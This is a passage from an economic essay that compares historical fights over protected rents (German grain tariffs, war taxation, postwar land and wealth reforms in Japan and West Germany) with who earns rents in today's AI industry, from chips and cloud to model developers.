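Some invented figures show how this can happen. A grain duty is worth 10 million marks a year to the estates and costs the steelmakers 4 million in higher wages. An iron duty is worth 10 million to the steelmakers and costs the estates 4 million in more expensive tools. Each group would oppose the other's duty on its own, but each gains 6 million if the two pass together, and everybody else pays for both.

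Historians call this bargain the marriage of iron and rye. The two partners had been political enemies, and the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used the government's other powers to unite them and widen the coalition. Industrialists also got laws against the socialists and a place in the governing majority, and they dropped their remaining demands for a more liberal constitution. Catholics got an end to the government's campaign against their church. Small farmers got quick relief from low prices, although Gourevitch thought loans to modernise would have served them better in the long run.

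The opponents included manufacturers of finished goods, shippers, dockers, shopkeepers, most other workers and many farmers in the west and south. Gourevitch thought they might have been a majority of the electorate. But they disagreed about religion, the constitution and working conditions, and little in daily life brought them together. The steelmakers were few and had formed an association in 1874. Olson's theory predicts this pattern, and Gourevitch cited Olson for it.

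Opponents of the grain duty won once, when Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, negotiated trade treaties between 1890 and 1894 that cut it to 35 marks. Landowners formed an Agrarian League in 1893 to fight the treaties. Caprivi had few allies at court or in the army, and he lost office in 1894. A 1902 law raised the duty on wheat to 55 marks, more than before the treaties.

France's interest groups and politicians reached much the same bargain as Germany's, though not until 1892. France was a republic in which all men could vote, and it had nobody like Bismarck and no class quite like the Junkers. This suggests that the German bargain did not depend solely on Bismarck or on a Prussian voting system that gave the rich extra weight. Gourevitch concluded that the form of government mattered less than the kind of group on each side. The winners in each country had an urgent interest in the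 result and an important position in the economy.

Other historians doubt that the Junkers were so eager for the law of 1879. *The "Coalition of 'Rye and Iron'" under the Pressure of Globalization* (Torp 2010) cites research that farmers' organisations in the 1870s cared more about reducing property taxes than about tariffs. The two aims were compatible, since customs revenue could replace property taxes. If this research is right, the grain duty began partly as a by-product of a tax dispute, and landowners fought hardest for it after it was in place.

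### Why British landowners didn't do the same

British landowners were also rich, titled and over-represented in Parliament, and the price of their wheat fell further than it had after repeal in 1846. Gourevitch gave two reasons why they didn't campaign for new duties as the Junkers did. Many had already turned from grain to meat and dairy products, which sold better when the industrial towns prospered. Many also had investments outside farming, which may already have divided landowners in 1846. Junkers, by contrast, usually depended on their estates for income, local power and social position.

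Steelmakers everywhere asked for protection, but they failed only in Britain. A Fair Trade League campaigned there for a system of duties that favoured the Empire. Bankers and shippers opposed it, and Gourevitch argued that most voters associated free trade with cheap food and the political reforms they had won since 1832. The long public campaign against the Corn Laws may therefore have mattered more in the 1880s than in 1846, because it made duties hard to bring back.

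Denmark kept its market open for a different reason. Most of its farms were small and run by their owners, which suited them to dairying. Danish farmers could buy cheap foreign grain as feed and sell butter and bacon, and the state helped them with cooperatives, technical advice and loans. The Junkers would have had to break up their estates to farm this way.

The beneficiaries were again divided, here because owners with other sources of income gave up protection more easily than owners without them. An AI developer that earns most of its income from other products might likewise accept the loss of a protective policy more readily than one that sells only access to its models. The German case also suggests that an isolated industry can keep its rent by trading support with another industry.

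### Land, labour and capital

*Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade* (Rogowski, 1987) offers a more general theory. It starts from Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson's 1941 theorem that trade benefits the owners of whatever a country has in abundance, compared with the rest of the world, and harms the owners of whatever is scarce there. Protection has the opposite effect. Rogowski added that cheaper transport works like a cut in every country's tariffs, and that groups that gain will try to turn their new money into political power.

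| Country, late 1800s | Plentiful | Scarce | Predicted conflict as trade grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Capital, labour | Land | Capitalists and workers against landowners |
| Germany | Labour | Capital, land | Workers against capitalists and landowners |
| United States | Land | Capital, labour | Farmers against capitalists and workers |

Rogowski judged which resources were plentiful in each country partly from what it sent abroad. Britain exported large amounts of capital, and about 5.1 million people left it for places outside Europe between 1871 and 1890. Nearly 2 million Germans left Europe in the same years, but Germany imported capital. His predictions fit the broad political alliances of the time, including small German farmers' support for the grain duty, which had puzzled earlier historians. They fit Denmark less well, because the theory treats all land alike, while Danish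 farmers gained from the cheap grain that hurt wheat growers.

Rogowski admitted that the theory predicts who will line up with whom but not who will win. The losers from trade won protection in Germany but not in Britain. In *Parties and interests in the ‘marriage of iron and rye'* (1998), Schonhardt-Bailey tested the theory on four Reichstag votes and found that it helped to explain change over time but left short-run anomalies. Michael Hiscox offers a way to reconcile it with Gourevitch's account in *Class Versus Industry Cleavages* (2003). If workers and investors can easily move to another industry, they care about wages or profits in general and divide by class. If they can't, they divide by industry, so a steelworker and a steel owner both want protection for steel.

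These comparisons assume that every country faced the same shock, which is only roughly true. O'Rourke found that the gap between American and local grain prices narrowed less in other European countries than in Britain, and that cheap grain raised real wages in Britain but lowered them elsewhere. Continental workers therefore had less reason than British workers to defend cheap imports. Bräuer and Kersting's *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation* found that the grain shock in Prussia reduced employment and total income, but not income per head, because people moved away. It also found no rise in political polarisation. The harm that German landowners predicted was therefore real, but migration limited some of the damage they wanted tariffs to prevent.

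The Junkers kept their estates through defeat in the First World War, the revolution that followed and a slump. They lost them in 1945, when the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany confiscated all farms above 100 hectares without compensation, and Poland and the Soviet Union took the land further east.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Before 1914, most European states taxed high incomes very lightly, even where poor men could vote. French men had the vote from 1848, but France had no general income tax until 1914. This fits poorly with theories such as Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which the poor use the vote to tax the rich.

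The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined the question in several articles and in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They collected the top income and inheritance tax rates in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. They then compared countries that mobilised for mass warfare with countries that didn't, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study of wheat parishes. They counted a country as mobilised if it fought a war with at least 2 percent of its population in the armed forces.

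| Country | Role in the First World War | Top income tax rate, 1913 | Highest rate by 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mass army | 8 percent | 60 percent |
| United States | Mass army | 7 percent | 77 percent |
| Germany | Mass army | 4 percent (Prussia) | 60 percent |
| France | Mass army | No income tax | 50 percent |
| Japan | At war, few troops | 22 percent | 36 percent |
| Spain | Neutral | No income tax | No income tax |

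On average, the top income tax rate in the mobilising countries rose from under 10 percent to around 50 percent, while in the other countries it stayed at less than half that level. There was a similar gap in inheritance tax. Extending the vote had little consistent effect on either tax, and left-wing parties don't explain much of the jump. For example, the French parliament that set the 50 percent rate in 1920 had a large conservative majority.

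Governments at war need money, but Scheve and Stasavage think they asked the rich for so large a part of it because of fairness. Once a state conscripts poor men to fight while owners stay at home and earn war profits, people can argue that taxing the rich restores equal treatment. British unions campaigned in 1916 for the "conscription of riches", soon after Parliament had conscripted men. Scheve and Stasavage found that such arguments became much more common in parliamentary debates during the war. Before it, supporters of progressive taxes had mostly said that the rich could better afford to pay, and opponents had replied that equal treatment meant the same rate for everyone.

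Elites may also have feared revolution, especially after Russia's in 1917. The neutral countries allow a partial test because they had unrest too. In November 1918, Switzerland had a general strike and a Dutch socialist leader called for revolution. Sweden's parliament agreed to universal suffrage soon after. Top tax rates rose in these countries, but by much less than in Britain or Germany. Fear of revolution seems to have helped extend the vote there without leading to equally large tax increases.

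One weakness of the evidence is that statutory top rates overstate what the rich paid, as they did in the United States in the 1950s. Another is that the mobilising countries also had larger war debts, more inflation and more wounded men than the others, and a comparison of about twenty countries can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of the sense of unfairness. The speeches help, but politicians may have used the argument about sacrifice because it was popular rather than because it persuaded them.

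Some of the war taxes didn't last. Congress cut the American top rate to 25 percent by 1925, whereas Britain's stayed at 50 percent or more in most years between the wars. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the fall in top rates since the 1970s partly to military technology. Railways had made armies of millions possible, but precise long-range weapons later made them unnecessary, so the argument for taxing the rich to match soldiers' sacrifice lost its force. Armies that rely on drones and AI need still fewer soldiers. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, ordinary people will find it harder to claim a share of the gains from AI on the basis of wartime sacrifice, though they could base a claim on lost jobs.

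### Scheidel's claim, and Sweden

The historian Walter Scheidel went further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), which covers inequality from the Stone Age to the present. He argued that only four kinds of violent shock have ever greatly reduced inequality: wars of mass mobilisation, revolutions such as Russia's and China's, the collapse of states, and plagues. The Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors' wages rose and rents fell. In his view, peaceful reform, elections and economic growth either did little or depended on an earlier shock.

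Sweden is a hard case for this claim because it has not fought a war since 1814 but still became one of the most equal countries in the world. Using tax records, Jesper Roine and Daniel Waldenström (2008) found in *The Evolution of Top Incomes in an Egalitarian Society* that the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from around a fifth early in the twentieth century to under a tenth by 1950 and about 4 percent by 1980. Most of the fall came before the welfare state grew large, and the main cause was a decline in income from capital.

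The Depression hurt Swedish owners directly. In March 1932 the industrialist Ivar Kreuger, whose companies had sold shares and bonds all over the world, killed himself, and his business collapsed. The Social Democrats took office that autumn without a majority, so in 1933 they made a deal with the Farmers' League. Farmers got higher food prices, and workers got public jobs at normal wages. The deal resembled the German bargain of 1879, except that farmers traded support with workers instead of steelmakers. Rogowski suggested that coalitions of this kind arose in Scandinavia because both land and labour were scarce there, though he called the idea speculative.

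In 1931 Swedish soldiers shot dead five people during a strike at Ådalen. In 1938 the main employers' association and the union federation signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden that set rules for negotiating and for strikes. Unions accepted that owners would control their companies, and the tax system favoured profits that stayed in the business. Families such as the Wallenbergs therefore kept control of large parts of Swedish industry, which compensated them as income became more equal.

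Scheidel answers that the Second World War affected Sweden even though it was neutral. Sweden had as many as 400,000 people under arms, out of a population of 6.3 million, and raised taxes steeply to pay for them. By Scheve and Stasavage's definition it still didn't mobilise for mass war, because it didn't fight. Scheidel's answer explains some of the tax increases in the 1940s, but not the deal of 1933 or the agreement of 1938, which came before the war. It also weakens the theory, because if preparing for somebody else's war counts as a violent shock, hardly any European country in the twentieth century could serve as a counterexample.

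Sweden also shows a limit of peaceful sharing, because unions with great bargaining power won higher wages and social insurance there but could not win ownership of companies. In 1976 the economist Rudolf Meidner and the union federation proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-run funds. Over a few decades the funds would have owned most of these companies. Businesses organised their largest demonstrations ever against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. Sweden later ended its inheritance and wealth taxes.

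Latin America provides a more recent peacetime case. Nora Lustig, Luis Lopez-Calva and Eduardo Ortiz-Juarez (2013) reported that the Gini coefficient fell in 13 of 17 countries there between 2000 and 2010. They credited a smaller pay premium for skilled workers and larger government payments to the poor. Brazil's Gini fell from about 0.59 to about 0.53. Scheidel considers such declines modest and notes that they began from very high levels. A more serious objection for the study of rents is that these figures come from household surveys, not tax records. When Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues added Brazilian tax records for 2006 to 2012, they found that workers near the bottom had caught up with those in the middle, but the income share of the richest 1 percent had hardly moved.

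Britain before 1914 fits the same description. The political scientist Theo Serlin compared places by how exposed their industries were to German imports. Between 1880 and 1910, imports worsened job prospects in the exposed places, and people there became more inclined to see the poor as deserving help. After 1900, once the Liberals had taken up welfare reform, the Conservatives lost votes there. Free trade thus helped create demand for redistribution without a war, and the Liberal government introduced old-age pensions in 1908. But the top rate of the income tax that helped pay for such reforms was still only 8 percent in 1913.

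Scheidel's claim is therefore better supported for large losses by owners than for inequality in general. Peaceful politics has raised the incomes of the poor several times. Among the cases here, only Sweden sharply reduced the share of the rich without going to war, and a depression and a nearby war helped it do so.

### Japan's land, fortunes and conglomerates

After Japan surrendered in 1945, American occupation authorities could order reforms that the Japanese parliament, the Diet, would not have passed on its own. Tenants farmed nearly half of the farmland and commonly paid about half their rice crop in rent. The Diet's first land reform, in December 1945, would have let resident landlords keep up to 5 hectares of rented land. The occupation authorities considered that far too generous, and a second law in October 1946 cut the limit to about 1 hectare in most of the country and let absentee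 landlords keep none.

The government bought the land above these limits and sold it to the tenants. It set the price at 1945 levels and paid landlords largely in bonds that ran for up to 24 years. Wholesale prices then rose about sixtyfold by 1949, so a 10,000-yen bond was worth roughly what 170 yen had been worth at the end of the war. Inflation wiped out nearly all of the landlords' compensation and let tenants pay off their farms with the proceeds of a few good sales.

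About 11,000 village committees carried out the land transfers. Each had ten elected members, normally five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land. The committees were unusually effective because their members knew who farmed which field, and the tenants, who stood to gain, held half the seats. By 1950 tenants farmed only about a tenth of the land.

The Diet also passed a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, in November 1946. It applied to households with more than 100,000 yen, at rates from 25 to 90 percent. The imperial family paid the most, about nine-tenths of its fortune. In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, the economist Barry Eichengreen compared proposals for such levies in several countries. Most failed because owners had time to delay the law in parliament and move their money out of reach. Britain's Cabinet had dropped a levy on war fortunes in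 1920. Eichengreen treated Japan as the exception, where owners could not defend themselves through the normal political process.

The third target was the zaibatsu, conglomerates that families controlled through holding companies. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, accounted for about a quarter of the capital of Japanese companies. A commission took the shares of 83 holding companies and of the leading families and sold them to employees and the public. The families received bonds that they couldn't sell for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of the value of these bonds too. Unlike Standard Oil's shareholders in 1911, the zaibatsu families lost their stakes.

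The authorities did much less to split the operating companies. They listed 325 for possible break-up early in 1948, but the American government had begun to want an economically strong Japan as an ally in the Cold War, and the authorities split only 11. Some of those later reunited, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 1964. Former zaibatsu companies formed new groups by buying each other's shares, and Japan allowed holding companies again in 1997, but the families never regained control.

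Most of the fall in Japan's top incomes came before the occupation's reforms. In *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan* (2008), Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez use tax statistics to show that the richest 1 percent received about 20 percent of income in 1938 and about 6 percent in 1945. They attribute this mainly to wartime controls on dividends and rents, and to inflation. During the war the government also paid tenants more than landlords for the same rice. Moriguchi and Saez argue that the occupation's reforms kept income from becoming concentrated again. In the United States, too, lasting institutions kept rents from returning after an emergency had removed them.

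### West Germany's burden-sharing law

After the war, West Germans quarreled over how to share its losses. In June 1948 the Western Allies replaced the old currency, and 100 old marks in a savings account became about 6.50 new ones. People who owned houses, factories or shares kept most of their wealth. About 8 million people had arrived from the lost eastern territories and other parts of eastern Europe, most of them with almost nothing. The Allies left German legislators to decide how to share the losses.

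The Equalisation of Burdens Act of 1952 charged owners half their net wealth as of the day after the currency reform, with relief for small holdings. They could pay in quarterly instalments until 1979. Somebody with 100,000 marks owed 50,000, or about 1,700 marks a year before interest. Most owners could pay this out of income without selling assets, and the burden shrank as the economy grew. Other levies fell on borrowers whose debts the currency reform had reduced.

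German tax offices collected the money, and a public fund paid it to refugees and to people who had lost their homes to bombing. By the early 1980s the fund had spent well over 100 billion marks, part of it from federal and state budgets. Recipients with small losses got back most of what they had lost, while owners of large eastern estates got back a small fraction. The refugees could vote and had organised, and in 1950 their new party won 23 percent of the vote in the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

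The long instalments made the levy acceptable but limited its effect. It moved income from people who had kept their property to people who had lost theirs, and left the ownership of industry largely unchanged. In tax records, the share of the richest 1 percent was more than 10 percent in the 1950s, compared with about 8 percent in Japan.

West German workers secured seats on company boards by threatening to strike. In 1947, British occupation officials gave them half the seats on the supervisory boards of steel companies. When it seemed the government might end this arrangement, about 96 percent of the steelworkers who voted backed a strike. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, reached an agreement with the unions in January 1951, and that spring parliament guaranteed workers half the seats in coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. A 1952 law gave workers a third of the seats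 in many other companies, and a 1976 law gave them nearly half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, though shareholders kept the deciding vote.

Workers' board seats have lasted, but they may not give workers a share of rents. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared smaller stock companies founded after August 1994, which no longer had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers, with slightly older ones that still did. It found no difference in wages, in the labour share, or in how far pay rose with a company's success. The steelworkers had half the seats, so this result doesn't settle what they gained. It is still discouraging evidence for anyone hoping to share AI developers' rents by putting workers or the public on their boards.

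| Reform | Who enforced it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's land reform, 1946 | Elected village committees under the occupation | It lasted, and landlords received a further payment in 1965 |
| Japan's capital levy, 1946 | Tax offices | It was a single charge |
| Zaibatsu dissolution, from 1946 | A liquidation commission | Companies regrouped, but the families did not return |
| German burden-sharing, 1952 | Tax offices and a public fund | Instalments ended in 1979, as planned |
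| German board seats, 1951 and 1952 | Courts and unions | Parliament extended them in 1976 and exempted some new companies in 1994 |

### Whether a crisis is necessary

A crisis alone was not enough to break up protected rents in any of these comparisons. Cheap grain ended the dominance of British landowners but led the German government to protect the Junkers. The Depression of the 1930s strengthened American unions and Swedish Social Democrats, but in Germany, as Rogowski points out, a slump of similar depth led to a dictatorship under which landowners had more influence than before. *Economic Crisis and Political Change in the United States* (2017) gives a plausible reason. Crises make existing institutions riskier to rely on and change what each group wants, so old coalitions break up. Which new coalition forms depends on other factors. On this evidence, the most important were whether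 the owners had other income, whether challengers could withhold something, and whether anyone could enforce the result.

Whether a crisis is necessary depends on the size of the change. Roosevelt began to prosecute trusts during a boom, and Britain introduced pensions in peacetime. But all the cases in which owners lost most of an asset, such as the Japanese landlords, the zaibatsu families and the Junkers in 1945, followed a military defeat. Unlike an ordinary slump, defeat put foreign armies in charge of countries where the owners had previously been able to block reform.

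There are too few cases to turn this into a rule. If half of all decades since 1800 contained a serious war, slump or wave of unrest, three episodes picked at random would all follow a crisis one time in eight. Scheve and Stasavage's data cover twenty countries but provide fewer than twenty independent cases, because the largest changes came from two world wars that hit many of the countries at once. Japan and West Germany had the same enemies and, in part, the same occupiers, so they are not independent tests of the effects of defeat. Italy, which also lost the war, kept most of its large private companies and passed a milder land reform in 1950.

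## Market data: who earns rents from AI and what protects them

The rents from AI are harder to trace than farm rents were in Japan in 1946, when village committees knew who owned each rice field and who farmed it. Each payment for AI passes through several companies. A law firm might pay an application firm for software that drafts contracts. The application firm pays an AI developer for each use of its model, the developer pays a cloud provider for compute, and the cloud provider buys chips.

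### Profits at each layer

So far NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, has kept most of the profit from AI. Its operating profit (profit before interest and tax) was $77.5 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI over a similar period.

| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Per dollar of revenue |
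|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents profit |
| Cloud | Amazon's cloud business, 2025 | $128.7 billion | $45.6 billion profit | 35 cents profit |
| AI developer | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 3 cents loss |
| AI developer | OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss | $1.09 loss |

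The Amazon figures cover a whole year and include ordinary web hosting. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* (The Information) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. Its loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter in the last seven, but lost money in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, it earned 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 19 cents (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third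 quarter*).

News reports also give a much larger loss, which is misleading. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could take shares instead of repayment. As the company became more valuable, so did the right to those shares, and the accounts record that increase as a loss.

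Most application firms are private and publish no accounts, but their bargaining position looks weak. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, points out that their suppliers can see which applications are succeeding from the volume and type of requests, and then sell a rival product. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding assistant and also sells its models to firms that make competing assistants.

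### Where $100 spent on Claude goes

For every $100 that customers paid for its Claude models in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $48.50 on compute and $43.10 on staff and other costs, which left $8.40 in operating profit. Its revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, and its compute cost $5.6 billion (Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

Tracing the $48.50 further requires some assumptions. Suppose the cloud provider makes the same 35 percent margin as Amazon, and four-fifths of its costs go to chips and related equipment, which is about their share of the cost of a data centre. Suppose also that it buys all of this from NVIDIA at NVIDIA's usual margin.

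| Part of the $100 | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff and other costs | $43.10 | Accounts |
| Anthropic's operating profit | $8.40 | Accounts |
| Cloud provider's profit | $17.00 | Assumed margin |
| Cloud provider's buildings, power and staff | $6.30 | Assumed share of costs |
| Chipmaker's profit | $16.90 | Assumed margin |
| Chipmaker's own costs | $8.30 | Assumed margin |

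On these assumptions, the chipmaker and the cloud provider together make about four times as much profit as Anthropic. How they split that profit is uncertain. A customer as large as Anthropic probably gets a better price than most, which would lower the cloud provider's margin. Anthropic also runs Claude on chips that Google and Amazon designed, and on those the cloud provider also keeps the profit that would otherwise go to a separate chipmaker. In the third quarter, Anthropic's $8.40 profit became a loss of about $3.30.

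Part of this profit is an ordinary return on capital, not rent. But the $43.10 probably includes some rent, because the few researchers who can build leading models can ask for a share of what they bring in.

AI developers are bidding against each other for chips and data centres, much as Ricardo's farmers did for good land. The supply of chips can grow, unlike that of land, so NVIDIA's income is closer to Marshall's quasi-rent and should shrink as rivals expand. Google already makes a competing chip. NVIDIA expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent next quarter (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). It has also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which may leave its competitors less factory capacity.

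### What investors expect Anthropic to earn

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. That was about twelve times the $141 billion or so it had raised before then (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The difference is mostly investors' estimate of future profits above an ordinary return. Some of it rewards the people who took the risk early, when the company could easily have failed.

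An investor who wants 8 percent a year from a company worth $1.75 trillion needs it to earn about $140 billion a year eventually. That is about twice Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of about $68 billion. As with the trusts' shares, the price could reflect either a moderate rent that investors think likely or an enormous one that they think unlikely. The estimate is also unstable. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week but stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December.

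### Compute as a barrier to new competitors

The compute shortage is good evidence that the leading firms' advantage could last. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute it orders years ahead. A new competitor without long contracts would have to pay the higher price or commit to spending huge sums before it had any customers.

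Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It must pay $447.5 billion of this by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). About $121 billion will go to Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI models (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

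But the same commitments could ruin Anthropic if its prices fell. By value, 70 percent of its main compute contracts are non-cancellable, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand fell short, Anthropic would still owe the money, and the cloud providers and chipmakers would keep collecting it.

### Whether the market will concentrate

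The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that competition among AI developers is fierce now but that the market tends towards concentration in a few firms. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest cost per answer. It can also use the same model in many lines of business. They also worry that companies operating in several layers of the AI industry could put rivals at a disadvantage.

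The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman go further and think AI may be a natural monopoly, like a town water company. They add a second mechanism, in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves as a result, and attracts still more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the opposing case in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online journal, by comparing the cost of training with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI $1 billion, answering users' questions cost it perhaps $5 billion a year, and its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. On those figures, one firm could serve all these users for $6 billion, while two firms sharing them would spend $7 billion, because each would have to train a model. AI therefore fits the strict definition of a natural monopoly. But the second firm adds only a sixth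 to the total cost, which is a small price for having a competitor, whereas a second railway firm would nearly double the total.

They also argue that followers catch up cheaply. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one in late 2024 for just over $5 million, though that figure leaves out the research before the training run. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these are about six months behind the best models.

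As for user data, they reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. How well this works depends on the quality of the problems, and a firm can write good ones without having many users.

Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that followed in August 2025. Meta added cheaper competition in October and November 2026. Its low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of ability, against 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Anthropic's best model scored 65, so Ember doesn't compete with it for the hardest work.

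### Why a six-month lead can be worth so much

Ricardo's theory of land helps explain why a market with free alternatives can still produce large rents. Suppose a free model saves a law firm $80 on a task and the best model saves it $100. The owner of the best model can charge up to $20. If the free model improves until it also saves $100, that rent disappears unless the best model has improved too. Open-weight models therefore limit the rent to the value of the lead, but they don't remove it as long as another model stays ahead.

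Customers have paid much more for leading models. A study by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, cited by Brookings, found that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Competition has also cost Anthropic little so far. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or about 3 percent, between the second and third quarters.

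Brookings attributes the dominance of closed models to lock-in, meaning that customers build their software around one model and find it expensive to switch. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, an older model, developers had to adapt hundreds of applications. But recent results suggest that customers move when quality changes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weak relative to its rivals' during the third quarter. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in that quarter, while OpenAI's sped up. If customers were locked in, a few months of weaker models should have mattered less. The figures don't rule out lock-in among the largest companies, which are the slowest to change their software.

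The lead could become harder to close. Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If the best model speeds up work on the next one, the leader could pull further ahead each time. Followers would also have capable models, so the size of this effect depends on how much better the leader's research tools are. Goldstein and Salib's case rests on falling costs and past growth in ability with compute, and those trends may not hold if AI speeds up research in this way.

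Their essay also sets aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, where most of the profit is. They may well be right that no single developer will dominate, but large rents could still go to the firms that supply all the developers. Korinek and Vipra's worry about companies that own several layers applies most directly to Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and sells applications.

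Goldstein and Salib would not intervene in the model market for now, even if one developer gained some power over prices, because the prospect of profiting from that power encourages developers to fund research. As with patents, this argument justifies a rent only large enough to cover the cost and risk of the research.

### How much users keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2 percent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. On his estimates, an innovator initially keeps about 7 percent of the gain, and that share shrinks by about a fifth each year as imitators arrive. An invention that saves the economy $100 a year would therefore earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and about $35 in total.

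If AI developers kept no larger a share of the value they create than past innovators did, Anthropic would need to add about $6.4 trillion a year to the economy to earn $140 billion. That is around a fifth of annual US output. Investors in November were therefore betting on a very large increase in output, or on the company keeping a much larger share of the gains.

Kshirsagar gives reasons to expect a larger share. American railways bought or merged with each other after the Panic of 1873, but farmers still kept most of what they gained from reaching distant markets. Regulators eventually limited freight rates, and the railways couldn't see which farms were most profitable and found it hard to go into farming themselves. No regulator limits what AI developers charge. Cloud companies already sell applications and can see how their customers use the models. Track laid in the 1880s was still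 useful in the 1920s, but chips wear out or become obsolete in one to three years, so there might be little cheap equipment for newcomers to buy after a crash.

His argument is strongest on chips and weaker on prices. AI developers mostly charge by the token, much as railways charged by weight and distance, so a law firm that earns $10,000 from an answer pays the same as a student who earns nothing. He describes Anthropic as tied to Amazon, but it now also has large contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He accepts that open-weight models could spread the gains widely.

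Users seem to be keeping most of the gains so far. In late 2024, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that consumers gained $97 billion a year beyond what they paid. The main providers' American revenue was about $7 billion, so on these figures users kept more than 90 percent of the combined total.

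But the method counts only private benefits. A student who uses AI to outdo other students reports a gain, although the others lose, and a translator who has lost work to AI may still value using it. The estimate was also made when developers gave most people free access and AI did far less paid work. It is weak evidence of how employers and workers will divide the gains once AI does whole jobs.

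### Policies that protect AI rents

Parliament could end the landowners' protection with one Act, but no single law protects AI rents, and repealing some of the policies that protect them would strengthen the leading firms.

| Protective policy | Whose rent it protects | Likely effect of ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, and contracts that ban copying a model's answers | AI developers' | Followers catch up sooner, so the rent shrinks |
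| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | AI developers' | Costs rise, and the richest firms gain ground |
| Limits on chip sales to China | American AI developers' | Their rent shrinks, and NVIDIA's may grow |
| Government control over the release of top models | Nobody's clearly, so far | Leaders release sooner |
| Tax breaks for data centres | Cloud providers', and landowners nearby | Costs rise for all, most painfully for newcomers |
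| Slow permits for data centres and power lines | Firms that already have sites | More compute, so the rent from scarcity shrinks |
| Public contracts | AI developers' | Little change |

Trade secrets matter less than in other industries, because a developer can keep its model on its own computers and sell only the answers. Rivals can still learn from the answers through distillation, training a new model to imitate a better one. Developers forbid this in their terms of service. If courts refused to enforce those terms, rivals could catch up faster, but the leaders might then restrict access to their best models, which would also hurt customers.

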